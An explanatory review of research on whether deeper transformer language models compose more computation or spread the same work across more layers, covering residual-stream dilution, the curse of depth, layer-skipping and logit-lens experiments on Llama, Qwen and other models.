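# Whether deeper language models compose more computation or spread the same computation across more layers

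## Layers, the residual stream and two ways to use extra depth

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The number of layers is the model's depth. The smallest GPT-2 (2019) has 12 layers, and Llama 2 70B (2023) has 80. Deeper models tend to score better, but the gains shrink as depth increases. It is not obvious what the added layers do. They might perform further steps of computation that a shallower model has no room for, or they might do the shallower model's work in smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) pose roughly this question in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

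### From tokens to a prediction

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The survey *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) describes the standard design as an embedding layer, a series of transformer layers and a prediction head. The embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The prediction head uses the final vector at a position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the whole model is called a forward pass, and it yields one new token. To produce a longer answer, the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

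Between the two ends, the model keeps one vector for each token position. These vectors form the residual stream, and each layer adds to them through two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted mix of information from those positions. A mask hides later tokens, so information travels only forward through the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sublayer works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

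All the models that matter most here share a layout known as the pre-norm transformer. With h for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the whole layer fits in two lines:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

next h = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, so a sublayer's output depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length. The plus signs matter more, because they mean that each sublayer reads a normalised copy but adds its output to the original stream, never overwriting it. A layer can therefore remove something only by adding its negative. Csordás and colleagues use "contribution" for the total a layer adds, which is the difference between next h and h.

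The final residual stream is the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. Each layer computes its contribution from a stream that already contains all the earlier ones, so the layers are not quite independent. The equations don't determine how much a contribution would change if an earlier one were missing, and much of the dispute over depth is about the size of that change.

In these equations, only layers 11 and higher can use what layer 10 adds to the stream at a given position, either at that position or, through attention, at later ones. Layer 9 cannot use it because each layer runs only once per forward pass, in order. Within a layer, the MLP can read what attention has just added, so an 80-layer model has at most 160 sublayers in sequence. That limits the length of any chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the last. A longer prompt does not raise the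 limit, because the model processes the extra positions in parallel. Each layer also has its own weights, so a fact stored only in layer 5's weights cannot help with a question the model first represents at layer 30.

Chain-of-thought reasoning lifts the limit on sequential steps because the model writes intermediate results out as text, and each token it writes is fed back in as input and passes through every layer again. The argument about depth concerns what happens inside a single pass.

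### Composition and spreading

A model can complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two steps. Some lower layers compute that Dallas is in Texas and add this to the residual stream. Some higher layers then combine "Texas" with "capital" and add "Austin". The second step cannot start until the first has finished. This is an example of composition, where a later layer uses an earlier layer's result to compute something further.

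The other way goes from the prompt to the answer without a middle step. Dallas, capitals and Austin occur together often enough in the training text that a model could learn to associate the words of the prompt directly with the answer. Each layer moves the stream a little further toward "Austin", and after twenty layers it is clearly the leading answer. If a deeper model makes forty moves of half the size, it is spreading, which means doing the same computation in more and smaller steps because more layers are available.

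Whether a model composes at all is a separate question from what it does with additional layers. A model could answer the Dallas question in two steps, and a deeper model from the same family could take the same two steps over twice as many layers. Both models would compose, but the deeper one would spread the same computation across more layers. The extra depth would add composition only if the deeper model could also answer a question with more steps, such as the capital of the state containing the city where some singer was born, in one pass and by working out the intermediate answers.

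*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three regimes. In "compositional assembly", which is composition in the sense above, each level of layers builds more abstract features out of the last. In "procedural assembly", the layers move the stream along a smooth path, as a computer follows a curve in short straight segments, and more layers make the segments shorter. In "ensemble averaging", many layers make similar, imperfect estimates of the same thing, and their errors partly cancel when the stream adds them up. The last two are both forms of spreading, but they differ in how much the layers depend on one another.

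### What each hypothesis predicts

If later layers compose, removing an earlier layer should change what they add, because they use its output. Under ensemble averaging, removing it should change little. In procedural assembly, each short segment starts where the last one ended, so later layers depend somewhat on earlier ones even though the result isn't a new computation. Finding that removing nearby layers barely changes what late layers add is therefore stronger evidence against composition than finding a change is for it.

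Composing and spreading also predict different effects of problem difficulty. Csordás and colleagues reason that a network that composes has to split a problem into parts, solve them and combine the solutions, and that it can pass results only upward. Problems with longer chains of steps should therefore occupy more layers, with later steps in later layers. Liu and colleagues expect the residual stream to settle early on simple inputs and keep changing in higher layers on hard ones. Spreading predicts no such difference, since it processes every input in the same gradual way. However, a model that composes might also show no difference between easy and hard questions, if it sends both through a fixed band of layers reserved for multi-step work.

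Comparing models of different depth, such as one with 24 layers and one with 48, distinguishes the two possibilities more sharply. If the deeper model composes more computation, it should build the same low-level features in the same early layers, so layer 12 should be similar in both models, and its top half should compute things with no counterpart in the shallower model. If it spreads the same computation across more layers, its layer 24 should resemble layer 12 of the shallower model, because both are halfway through that computation, and each layer should contribute less as depth increases.

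Ensemble averaging also predicts a definite curve for how the loss falls with depth. The loss is the standard measure of prediction error in training, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If n layers each make an estimate with an independent error of variance σ², the average of their estimates has an error of variance σ²/n. Close to its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/n, halving when the number of layers doubles. Composition gives no universal curve, because the benefit of another layer depends on how much of the training text needs one more step. A smooth path often gives a power law too, so the shape of the curve alone cannot single out averaging. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (late 2026) still treats composition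 and averaging as complementary accounts of how networks use depth, neither of which fully explains where the scaling comes from.

### Three ways to look inside

The most direct intervention is layer skipping. The experimenter runs a prompt once and records the residual stream after every layer, then runs it again with the stream passed unchanged around one layer, s, so that the layers above work without its contribution. Csordás and colleagues measure the effect on a later layer as the size of the change in that layer's contribution, divided by the size of its original contribution. A value of 0 means that the later layer's contribution did not change. They can also skip layer s only at earlier tokens and look for effects only at later ones, which separates work on the current prediction from results that the model uses again at later tokens. Skipping is crude because the layers above s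 receive a stream unlike any in training, so a large effect may come from the unfamiliar input as much as from the loss of something they needed from s.

Causal patching replaces a vector inside the model with one recorded on another prompt, rather than removing a layer's contribution as skipping does. For example, we can run the prompt about Dallas, then the same prompt with Oakland, whose state capital is Sacramento. Next, we rerun the Dallas prompt, but after a chosen layer we replace the vector at "Dallas" with the one recorded at "Oakland". If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the later layers still used information from that position. If it stays "Austin", the information they used had already moved to other positions. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows where the information is and when the model uses it.

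The logit lens applies the model's final output step, including normalisation, to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers and leaving the model unchanged. This gives a probability distribution over next tokens at every layer. On the Dallas prompt, the top predictions might change from vague guesses to place names to "Austin". The method assumes that middle layers encode information the way the last layer does, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the lens gave no plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also warns that the output is hard to interpret even where the lens seems to work, because features may change their representation from layer to layer. An answer the lens does not show may therefore still be in the residual stream in another form. Pairing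 the lens with an intervention helps, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence et al., 2026) does with patching on stories about family relationships.

### How the question arose

Suspicion about depth is older than language models of the present kind. Residual connections, the plus signs in the two equations, come from image recognition, where they made it possible to train networks with more than a thousand layers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed an unexpected reason for their success. With two blocks f₁ and f₂ and an input y, the output is

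y + f₁(y) + f₂(y + f₁(y))

and at each block the data can either go through or go around. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ routes from input to output, most of them much shorter than the full stack. Deleting a block closes half of the routes and leaves the rest open.

Veit and colleagues then deleted blocks from trained networks. In VGG, an older design without residual connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, almost no single deletion had a noticeable effect. Deleting ten blocks left only about one route in a thousand, but the error rate was still around 20%. The error also rose gradually as they shuffled more blocks. Most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came through routes only 10 to 34 layers deep.

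Counting routes somewhat overstates the case for the still influential picture of many shallow networks voting. The last term above is f₂ applied to the sum of y and f₁(y), and because f₂ is nonlinear, the term does not split into one part for y and another for f₁(y). Any composition would occur in that term. The deletion experiments are better evidence than the algebra, but they were done on image classifiers.

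Similar results for language models followed. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) removed blocks of layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input, then trained the models a little further to repair the damage. Llama 2 models kept their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until about half of their layers were removed, and then fell abruptly to chance level. Accuracy dropped sooner in other models, at 35% of layers removed for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen family.

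Recalling facts needs little composition, so the results where pruning hurt are more informative. On Llama 2 70B, scores on GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and HellaSwag (common-sense completions) fell with any amount of pruning. Scores on MMLU held up even when the model wrote out a chain of thought, which suggests that the length of the answers did not cause the drop. Gromov and colleagues infer that shallow layers matter most for storing knowledge and deep ones for reasoning. That is plausible, but a lower mathematics score shows only that the removed layers did something useful, not that they composed computation.

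In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the intervention involved the first layer or, in Pythia, swapped the last two. Swapping did less damage than deleting. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which each layer needs the previous layer's output, at least on the ordinary text they used.

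They proposed four stages, with blurred boundaries, based on these and other measurements. The lowest layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the context. From about the halfway point, an ensemble of components turns those features into candidate tokens, and the last layers sharpen the choice. On this account, a model may well compose in its first half and average in its second.

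Researchers who trace individual mechanisms, or circuits, have found some that clearly need several layers. The best known is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern and depends on attention heads in two different layers. The head in the lower layer marks each token with the token before it, and the head in the higher layer uses those marks to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what came after. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, going through Texas to reach Austin.

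Csordás and colleagues started from this tension between models that keep working without a layer and circuits that would fail if they lost one. Every test above requires access to the residual stream, so they needed models with public weights and began with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* published at the NeurIPS conference adds OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of their prompts are mathematics problems, because earlier studies had found that interfering with layers does the most harm there, and if models compose computation on any task, they should do so on these problems.

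## Why later layers change the residual stream less

One simple measure of a layer's effect is the length (norm) of its contribution divided by the length of the residual stream it enters. Csordás and colleagues measured this ratio for each of the 80 layers in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K. The average ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the model. It drops sharply around the middle, most of all in the attention sublayers, and stays low until it rises again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B models in the same family show much the same drop.

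The contributions do not get shorter in absolute terms. Both lengths grow with depth, but the stream's grows faster.

### Erasing and strengthening

Length alone doesn't show what a contribution does to the stream, so Csordás and colleagues also measured direction. The cosine similarity between a contribution c and the stream h is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(c, h) = (c · h) / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

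If each feature of the text has its own direction in the stream, at right angles to the others, then a value near zero means the layer is writing a new feature, a negative value means its contribution points partly against the stream and erases something, and a positive value means it strengthens what is already there.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the value is near zero at the first layer, which fits the idea that this layer mostly brings in context from neighbouring tokens. The value is mostly positive over the next few layers, then largely negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it abruptly becomes positive, at about the layer where the contributions shrink. The other Llama and Qwen models show a similar pattern.

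The first half of the model rewrites much of the residual stream, while the second half mostly reinforces what is already there. This looks like gradual refinement of an answer. Reinforcement also affects later layers less than its size suggests, because any part of a contribution that points in the same direction as the whole stream only makes the stream longer, and the next sublayer's normalisation removes that change.

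### How addition dilutes each layer

Part of the decline follows from the pre-norm design, whatever the layers compute. Each sublayer reads a normalised input, so at the start of training all sublayers produce outputs of about the same size. The norm of the residual stream grows as these outputs are added, so each later output is smaller relative to the stream and changes its direction less.

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, work this out for independent random vectors of length 1. Such vectors are nearly at right angles in a space of thousands of dimensions, so their squared lengths add up. If the embedding also has length 1, the stream entering layer l is the sum of l vectors and has length √l. The relative contribution is therefore

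1/√l

At layer 4 the stream has length 2, the ratio of the update's length to the stream's is 0.5, and the layer turns the stream by about 27 degrees. At layer 64 the stream has length 8, the ratio is 0.125, and the turn is about 7 degrees. The sum of these turns over all layers grows only as the square root of depth, so a model with four times as many layers has about twice the total turn.

Layer 64 could make up for this by producing an output eight times as long. Since its input has a fixed size, it would need larger weights, but most training runs use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Csordás and colleagues give this as the reason layers do not fully compensate. A layer can get around this limit through the learned gain that multiplies each normalisation's output, and Franke and colleagues think this gain probably accounts for the large outputs they see in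 deep layers. Normalisation also removes the stream's length from the layer's input, so the layer can match its output only to the typical length at that depth, and will turn some tokens too much and others too little (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*). The developers of the Kimi models call the shrinking share "dilution", according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

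The 1/√l example applies equally whether the vectors are forty small corrections to one guess or forty results each built on the last. Spreading predicts smaller late contributions, but a pre-norm model that composed at every layer would tend to show them too.

The example predicts a smooth decline, from 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.13 at layer 60, with almost no change between layers 40 and 41, but the measurements for Llama 3.1 70B show a plateau, a sharp drop and a late rise. Evidently, the outputs of the layers in the first half grow at least as fast as the stream, and so do those of the last few layers. Dilution means that later layers need larger outputs to make the same relative change, but the position of the drop must come from something the model learned.

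### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that pre-norm is the root cause of ineffective deep layers, and that it affects training as well as the finished model.

Their argument starts with the variance of the entries in the stream vector, σ², which is proportional to the squared length if the entries average zero. They assume that the inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in every layer. They also allow a layer's output to be partly aligned with the stream. With constants set to 1, each layer then changes the variance roughly as follows:

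next σ² ≈ σ² (1 + 1/σ)

From this they derive that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, though they state in the abstract only that it grows exponentially. Under the recursion itself, the variance grows roughly as the square of depth, because the right-hand side, σ² + σ, is almost exactly (σ + ½)², so σ rises by about half a unit per layer. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth, as in the example with independent vectors.

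The second step concerns the derivative of a sublayer's output with respect to its input, which describes how a small change in the stream passes through. Because of the plus sign, this derivative is

I + (derivative of the sublayer) × (derivative of the normalisation)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a change as it was. Normalisation divides by σ, so its derivative carries a factor of about 1/σ, a point that *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also makes. As σ grows, the second term fades and the layer approaches an identity map: whatever enters comes out nearly unchanged. This is much the same fact as the shrinking relative contribution, expressed in derivatives.

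Sun and colleagues bound the derivative of the whole stack by a product with one factor per layer, each of the form 1 + A/σ + B/σ², with A and B constant. If the variance grows exponentially with depth, the later factors are practically 1, so the product levels off at a fixed number. They conclude from this that very deep layers do almost nothing. However, their recursion implies that the variance grows quadratically, in which case the product keeps rising as a power of depth.

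Measured growth can be faster than either derivation allows. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports Heimersheim and Turner's finding that the stream's length grows exponentially across the layers of several trained models, and that the weight matrices writing into the stream grow at a similar rate. This counts against the curse, because a stream can only get 5% longer at every layer if every layer adds at least 5% of its length. Contributions fade when they grow more slowly than the stream, which can't be determined from the stream's length alone.

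The experiments are more persuasive than the bounds. Sun and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen 3 models, without retraining, and found that many layers after about the 18th made little difference to MMLU scores. They also measured the angle between successive states of the residual stream, on a scale where 1 is 180 degrees. The angle fell below 0.2 after layer 18 in DeepSeek-7B and approached zero over the last third of the layers in Llama 2 13B. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after each addition (post-norm), deep layers mattered more than early ones.

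BERT differs from the others in many ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first did little harm to accuracy on an easy science test. In the post-norm model, the early layers were the ones that could be removed with little harm. This is good evidence that pre-norm influences where the weak layers are. But the post-norm model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 26.95, slightly worse than the pre-norm model's 26.73, so the experiment doesn't show that strong late layers make a better model.

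### Scaling the normalised input

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of each normalisation in layer l by a fixed factor:

scaled input = Norm(h) × 1/√l

Layer 4 then receives its input at half the usual size, and layer 64 at an eighth. Smaller inputs produce smaller outputs, so the stream's variance grows more slowly. In the paper's analysis, the upper bound on this variance falls from exponential to less than quadratic, and the bound on the derivative no longer levels off. The factor adds no parameters and requires no tuning.

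In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance in the last layer reached about 175 during ordinary training and about 25 with scaling. Scaling also improved perplexity at every model size tested. The table below includes an older method, scaled initialisation, which gives some weights smaller starting values in deeper models.

| Model size | Pre-norm | With scaled initialisation | With LayerNorm Scaling |
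|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 26.73 | 26.04 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 21.92 | 20.98 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 19.58 | not reported | 18.20 |
| 1B | 17.02 | not reported | 15.71 |

The final loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell from 2.69 to 2.50. That is a large gain, but the training run used only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, which is very few by current standards.

As the middle column shows, scaled initialisation achieved about 70% of the improvement at 130M and 60% at 250M, yet Sun and colleagues report that it did not stop the variance from growing during training. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than low variance in the finished model.

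In the example with independent vectors, shrinking late outputs makes late layers count for less, so it is also odd that scaling should help them. If output shrinks in proportion to input, layer 64 adds a vector of length 0.125 to a stream of length about 2.4, and its relative contribution falls from 0.125 to about 0.05. Scaling can help late layers only if training responds to it, for instance by making the outputs less aligned or the late weights larger. In later comparisons, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no improvement in the use of depth with LayerNorm Scaling, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that loss with the method got worse beyond 96 layers.

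Figliolia and Millidge, at Zyphra, designed a model that stores the stream's direction and length separately, so that how far each layer turns the direction does not depend on the length. They compared it with ordinary models of 18 to 40 layers, all with about 900 million parameters. The total turn grew more slowly than the number of layers in the ordinary models, as expected from dilution, and roughly in proportion to it in the new design. The new design improved HellaSwag accuracy by 0.9 percentage points at 18 layers and 1.9 at 40. Its other changes, such as a learned gate on each layer, could explain some of the gain, but a gain that grows with depth is what one would expect if dilution hurts performance.

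### When sparsity helps

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, asked whether common design choices already limit the variance. They used "sparsity" to mean anything that reduces the number of weights, positions or separate paths used in a computation. They counted a layer as useful if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%.

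In the first experiment, the models had 12 to 32 layers and the same width. The share of useful layers fell from 0.75 to 0.53 as depth increased. A table in the same work lists 12 useful layers out of 12 and 18 out of 32, which gives higher shares but the same trend. By that count, adding 20 layers produced only six more useful ones, and perplexity fell slightly, from 13.72 to 13.47.

Several kinds of sparsity then went with lower variance and more useful layers in 16-layer models:

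- Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered perplexity from 15.63 to 14.83 and raised the useful share from 0.75 to 0.81.
- Training on sequences of 2,048 tokens rather than 256, with the same compute, raised the share from 0.69 to 0.81.
- Having all 16 query heads share one set of keys and values halved the variance and raised the share from 0.81 to 0.87.
- Replacing each MLP with a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only a few of many small networks, cut the variance to about a third and raised the share from 0.81 to 0.94.

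These differences are small. One layer out of 16 is about 0.06, so the step from 0.75 to 0.81 is a single layer crossing the 10% threshold. The mixture-of-experts model's better perplexity is unsurprising, since it had 7 billion parameters in total and its dense counterpart had 1 billion.

Weight decay is supposed to stop late layers from compensating, but it also restrains the early layers, which keeps the residual stream smaller for the layers above. At moderate strength the second effect seems to outweigh the first. At a setting of 1.0 the variance was lower still, but the useful share fell to 0.69, and at 3.0 the model collapsed. Sequences of 8,192 tokens also lowered the variance but made perplexity worse. Muhtar and colleagues call this over-dampening. Low variance is therefore not enough to make layers useful. The researchers describe their theory as qualitative. It leaves out normalisation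 and assumes that the weights are independent of the sparsity pattern.

The best recipe combined longer sequences, stronger weight decay, shared keys and values, and a mixture of experts. In a 32-layer model, it raised the useful share from 0.53 to 0.75 and average accuracy on two tests by 4.6 points. Because the recipe changed so many things at once, this is more a practical result than a test of the variance explanation.

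### Small contributions can still matter

A layer with a small contribution can still be important. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the two most likely next tokens are "Austin" and "Dallas". Which one ranks higher depends only on the stream's component along one direction, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. If that component is 1 in favour of "Dallas", a contribution of length 2 in the opposite direction changes the answer to "Austin", although its relative size is only 0.02. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes the output predictions about as much as skipping an early one.

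The length of the stream is also a questionable measure because of outlier dimensions, which the *Primer* describes as a few entries of the vector that are far larger than the rest. These entries can account for much of the length, so a layer may substantially change the others and still have a low ratio.

Cosine similarity also has problems. Models probably store more features than the stream has dimensions (superposition), so the features cannot all be at right angles, and writing a new feature may register as strengthening or erasing an old one. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that when a layer writes something new while also strengthening or erasing, the cosine does not reflect the new part. A layer that replaced "Dallas" with "Texas", which is a step of composition, could therefore look like a layer that only erased "Dallas".

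The drop in contribution size in later layers is not universal either. Contributions shrink less in the late layers of Qwen 3 8B and 14B than in those of the Llama models, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, all layers make sizeable contributions, and the late ones contribute more than the early ones. Qwen 3 32B is a pre-norm transformer like the others, so the pre-norm design does not necessarily make the second half of a model contribute less.

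## Whether later layers build on what earlier layers computed

To test whether later layers use a layer's contribution, researchers can remove it and record what changes in the layers above. This is more direct than measuring the contribution's length or direction, neither of which shows whether any later layer uses it. Several later layers may need a result held in a small contribution, even when a large one matters only to the output.

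### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues compare a normal run with one that skips layer s. If c is what a later layer adds in the normal run and c̄ is what it adds in the second run, the effect of layer s on that layer is

effect = ‖c − c̄‖ / ‖c‖

Suppose layer 30 normally adds a vector of length 10. If skipping layer 20 changes this vector by a vector of length 1, the effect is 0.1. If layer 30 adds nothing when layer 20 is skipped, the effect is 1. The effect can exceed 1 when the new vector points in a very different direction.

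Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, which makes 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. For each pair, Csordás and colleagues take the earlier layer's maximum effect on the later one over all tokens in ten GSM8K problems. They use the maximum because the model may use some late layers only in the rare cases when a deep computation requires them, and an average would hide those cases. A low maximum is much better evidence than a high one, because it means that the later layer did not depend much on the earlier one at any token in the sample, while a single unusual token can produce a high maximum.

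Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changes what many later layers add. Skipping one in the second half has much less effect on what later layers add, but it changes the output probabilities about as much.

These two facts are consistent because the output step uses the sum of all contributions. If layers 60 and 70 each add to the score for "Austin", skipping layer 60 removes its contribution but leaves layer 70's unchanged. Ensemble averaging would produce this pattern, but so would a division of labour in which one late layer favours place names and another suppresses words that the text has just used. The test shows that late layers work largely independently, but not that they make similar estimates.

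Some of this independence follows from dilution. If layer 60 adds a vector only 5% as long as the stream, skipping it changes layer 61's normalised input by roughly 5% at most, which will usually change layer 61's output little. The smaller contributions and smaller effects are therefore not separate pieces of evidence. Layer 61 could still depend strongly on layer 60 if it were very sensitive to the direction of that vector, but the low maxima suggest that such sensitivity is rare in the second half.

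Skipping a layer can also affect a distant one indirectly, through the layers in between. Removing layer 20 changes layer 21, which changes layer 22, and so on. To find direct dependence, Csordás and colleagues subtract one layer's contribution from the recorded input of each later layer separately, without passing the resulting changes on to the layers after it. When they count only effects on later tokens, a few isolated pairs of layers stand out, some of them far apart. In these pairs, the higher layer uses something that the lower one wrote at an earlier token, as an induction head does.

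Llama 3.1 70B composes computation in some places. The circuits that researchers have traced mostly combine several simple operations into one larger one. Csordás and colleagues know of no evidence for a more flexible kind of composition, in which a model sometimes outputs a mechanism's result directly and sometimes passes it to another high-level mechanism.

### What late layers leave for later tokens

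In the first experiment, Csordás and colleagues skip layer s at every token, including the one whose prediction they measure. In the second, they skip it only up to a random position in the text and measure the effects only on tokens after that position. Those later tokens pass through every layer, so the skip can affect them only through attention to earlier positions. This test should detect intermediate results that later tokens use, such as a subtotal in a word problem.

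The second half of Llama 3.1 70B has almost no effect on later tokens' contributions, apart from a few layers at the very top. It also affects later predictions much less than the first half does. The 8B and 405B models behave the same way. In the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model, every layer affects later predictions somewhat more, but the gap between the halves remains. The contrast is weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B.

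The order of the layers explains some of this. Only layers 76 to 80 can use what layer 75 writes at an earlier token, while sixty layers can use a result from layer 20. Storing results for later tokens in the last few layers therefore does little to improve performance, even in a model that composes as much as possible. However, this would produce a gradual decline towards the last layer, while the measurements show a change around the middle.

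Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, works differently. Skipping one of its lower layers at earlier tokens hardly changes the other lower layers at later tokens, but the layers from about layer 40 onwards depend on nearly all the earlier ones. A single layer appears to bring over most of the information from earlier tokens at once, combining features that many previous layers wrote. The lower layers seem to accumulate features in parallel, which the model combines past the halfway point. This late composition is the clearest exception to the claim that the second half only refines, although the last layers of Qwen 3 32B also have little effect on later tokens.

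If what late layers compute at earlier tokens isn't useful to later tokens, a model should be able to process most of its prompt without those layers. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, tried this to make models respond faster. They skip the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one, then use the full model for that token and for the whole answer. The upper layers still need keys and values, the vectors that attention reads, at the earlier positions, so each one computes them from the residual stream at the point where the skipping began.

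With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3% on GSM8K, down from 79.7%. A different method, which removed a quarter of the layers for both the prompt and the answer, reduced the score to 0.4%. He and colleagues also varied the share of skipped layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images. They tested it on GSM8K and HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from more than one document.

| Layers skipped for prompt tokens | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
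|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 20% | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| 33% | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |

This is good support for the finding about later tokens, and it comes from actual answers rather than distances between vectors. But the HotpotQA score almost halves between 40% and 50%, so the layers just above the middle of this model compute something at prompt tokens that later tokens need. The GSM8K score hardly changes over the same range. A short word problem requires little information from distant passages, and the model writes its intermediate results into the answer, where it still uses every layer. Csordás and colleagues ran their skipping tests on GSM8K, so they may have underestimated what the third quarter of the layers does for long documents.

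When He and colleagues also left out the upper layers' keys and values for the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K fell to 2.1%. Late layers evidently use earlier tokens, but they work almost as well with representations of those tokens from two thirds of the way up the model as with the usual ones.

It works less well when the model has to copy something exactly. Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, tested whether models could retrieve strings hidden in long prompts after skipping most of the upper layers. Their method predicts the input each late layer would have received, using a linear map fitted in advance for that layer. In early trials, the model got the last digit of a hidden number wrong until they ran the tokens containing digits through every layer. The maps improved retrieval by 40 to 50 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, compared with copying the middle layer's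 state as He and colleagues do.

A linear map applied to the vector at one position cannot bring in information from other tokens or perform the nonlinear steps that new features usually require. Its ability to replace so many layers suggests that much of their processing of earlier tokens only re-encodes information already present. Some of that processing does more, since retrieval still improved when Johnston and Smith ran the prompt tokens most relevant to the question through every layer.

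### How the prediction takes shape

If late layers do little for one another or for later tokens, they must mainly affect the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues check this with the logit lens, comparing the prediction after each layer with the final output. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are the same, and the top-five overlap, which is the share of the five most likely tokens that the two distributions have in common. In Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence begins to fall and the overlap begins to rise steeply around the middle layers, at about the same point where the layers' contributions shrink and stop affecting later tokens.

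They conclude that the second half of the layers makes small adjustments to the probabilities for the next token. They consider this wasteful, since most uses of a model depend only on the few most likely tokens.

The changes coincide less closely in other models. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the tests on Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They found the same contrast between the halves when skipping layers. For the other tests, they recorded the layer where contributions change from erasing the stream to strengthening it, the layer where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3.

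| Model and number of layers | Contributions start strengthening | KL divergence halves | Overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 48 layers | Layer 30 | Layer 40 | Layer 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, 64 layers | Layer 46 | Layer 57 | Layer 59 |

These figures are for GSM8K. In the 14B model, about 15 layers lie between the first change and the last. Contributions in those layers mostly reinforce the stream, yet the lens's top five tokens overlap little with the final top five. The layers may still be computing something, or they may hold the answer in a form that the lens cannot decode. Either way, it is hard to describe the whole second half of this model as refining a nearly finished distribution. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and Hu and colleagues warn that the lens measures are unstable. For one 1.5B model, the KL measure gives layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on a harder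 mathematics test.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, read a prediction from each layer with the tuned lens, which passes the layer's residual stream through a learned linear map before the output step. They found a process they call "guess-then-refine". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction on Wikipedia text is one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the", more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the last layer. Later layers replace about 80% of these early common-token predictions and almost all early predictions of rare tokens.

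"Guess" may be too strong a word for the first stage. Training makes the tuned lens match the final output as closely as possible. When the stream contains little information about the next token, the closest match is a prediction based on how often each token occurs overall. A top prediction of "the" may therefore mean only that the stream at that layer contains nothing more specific.

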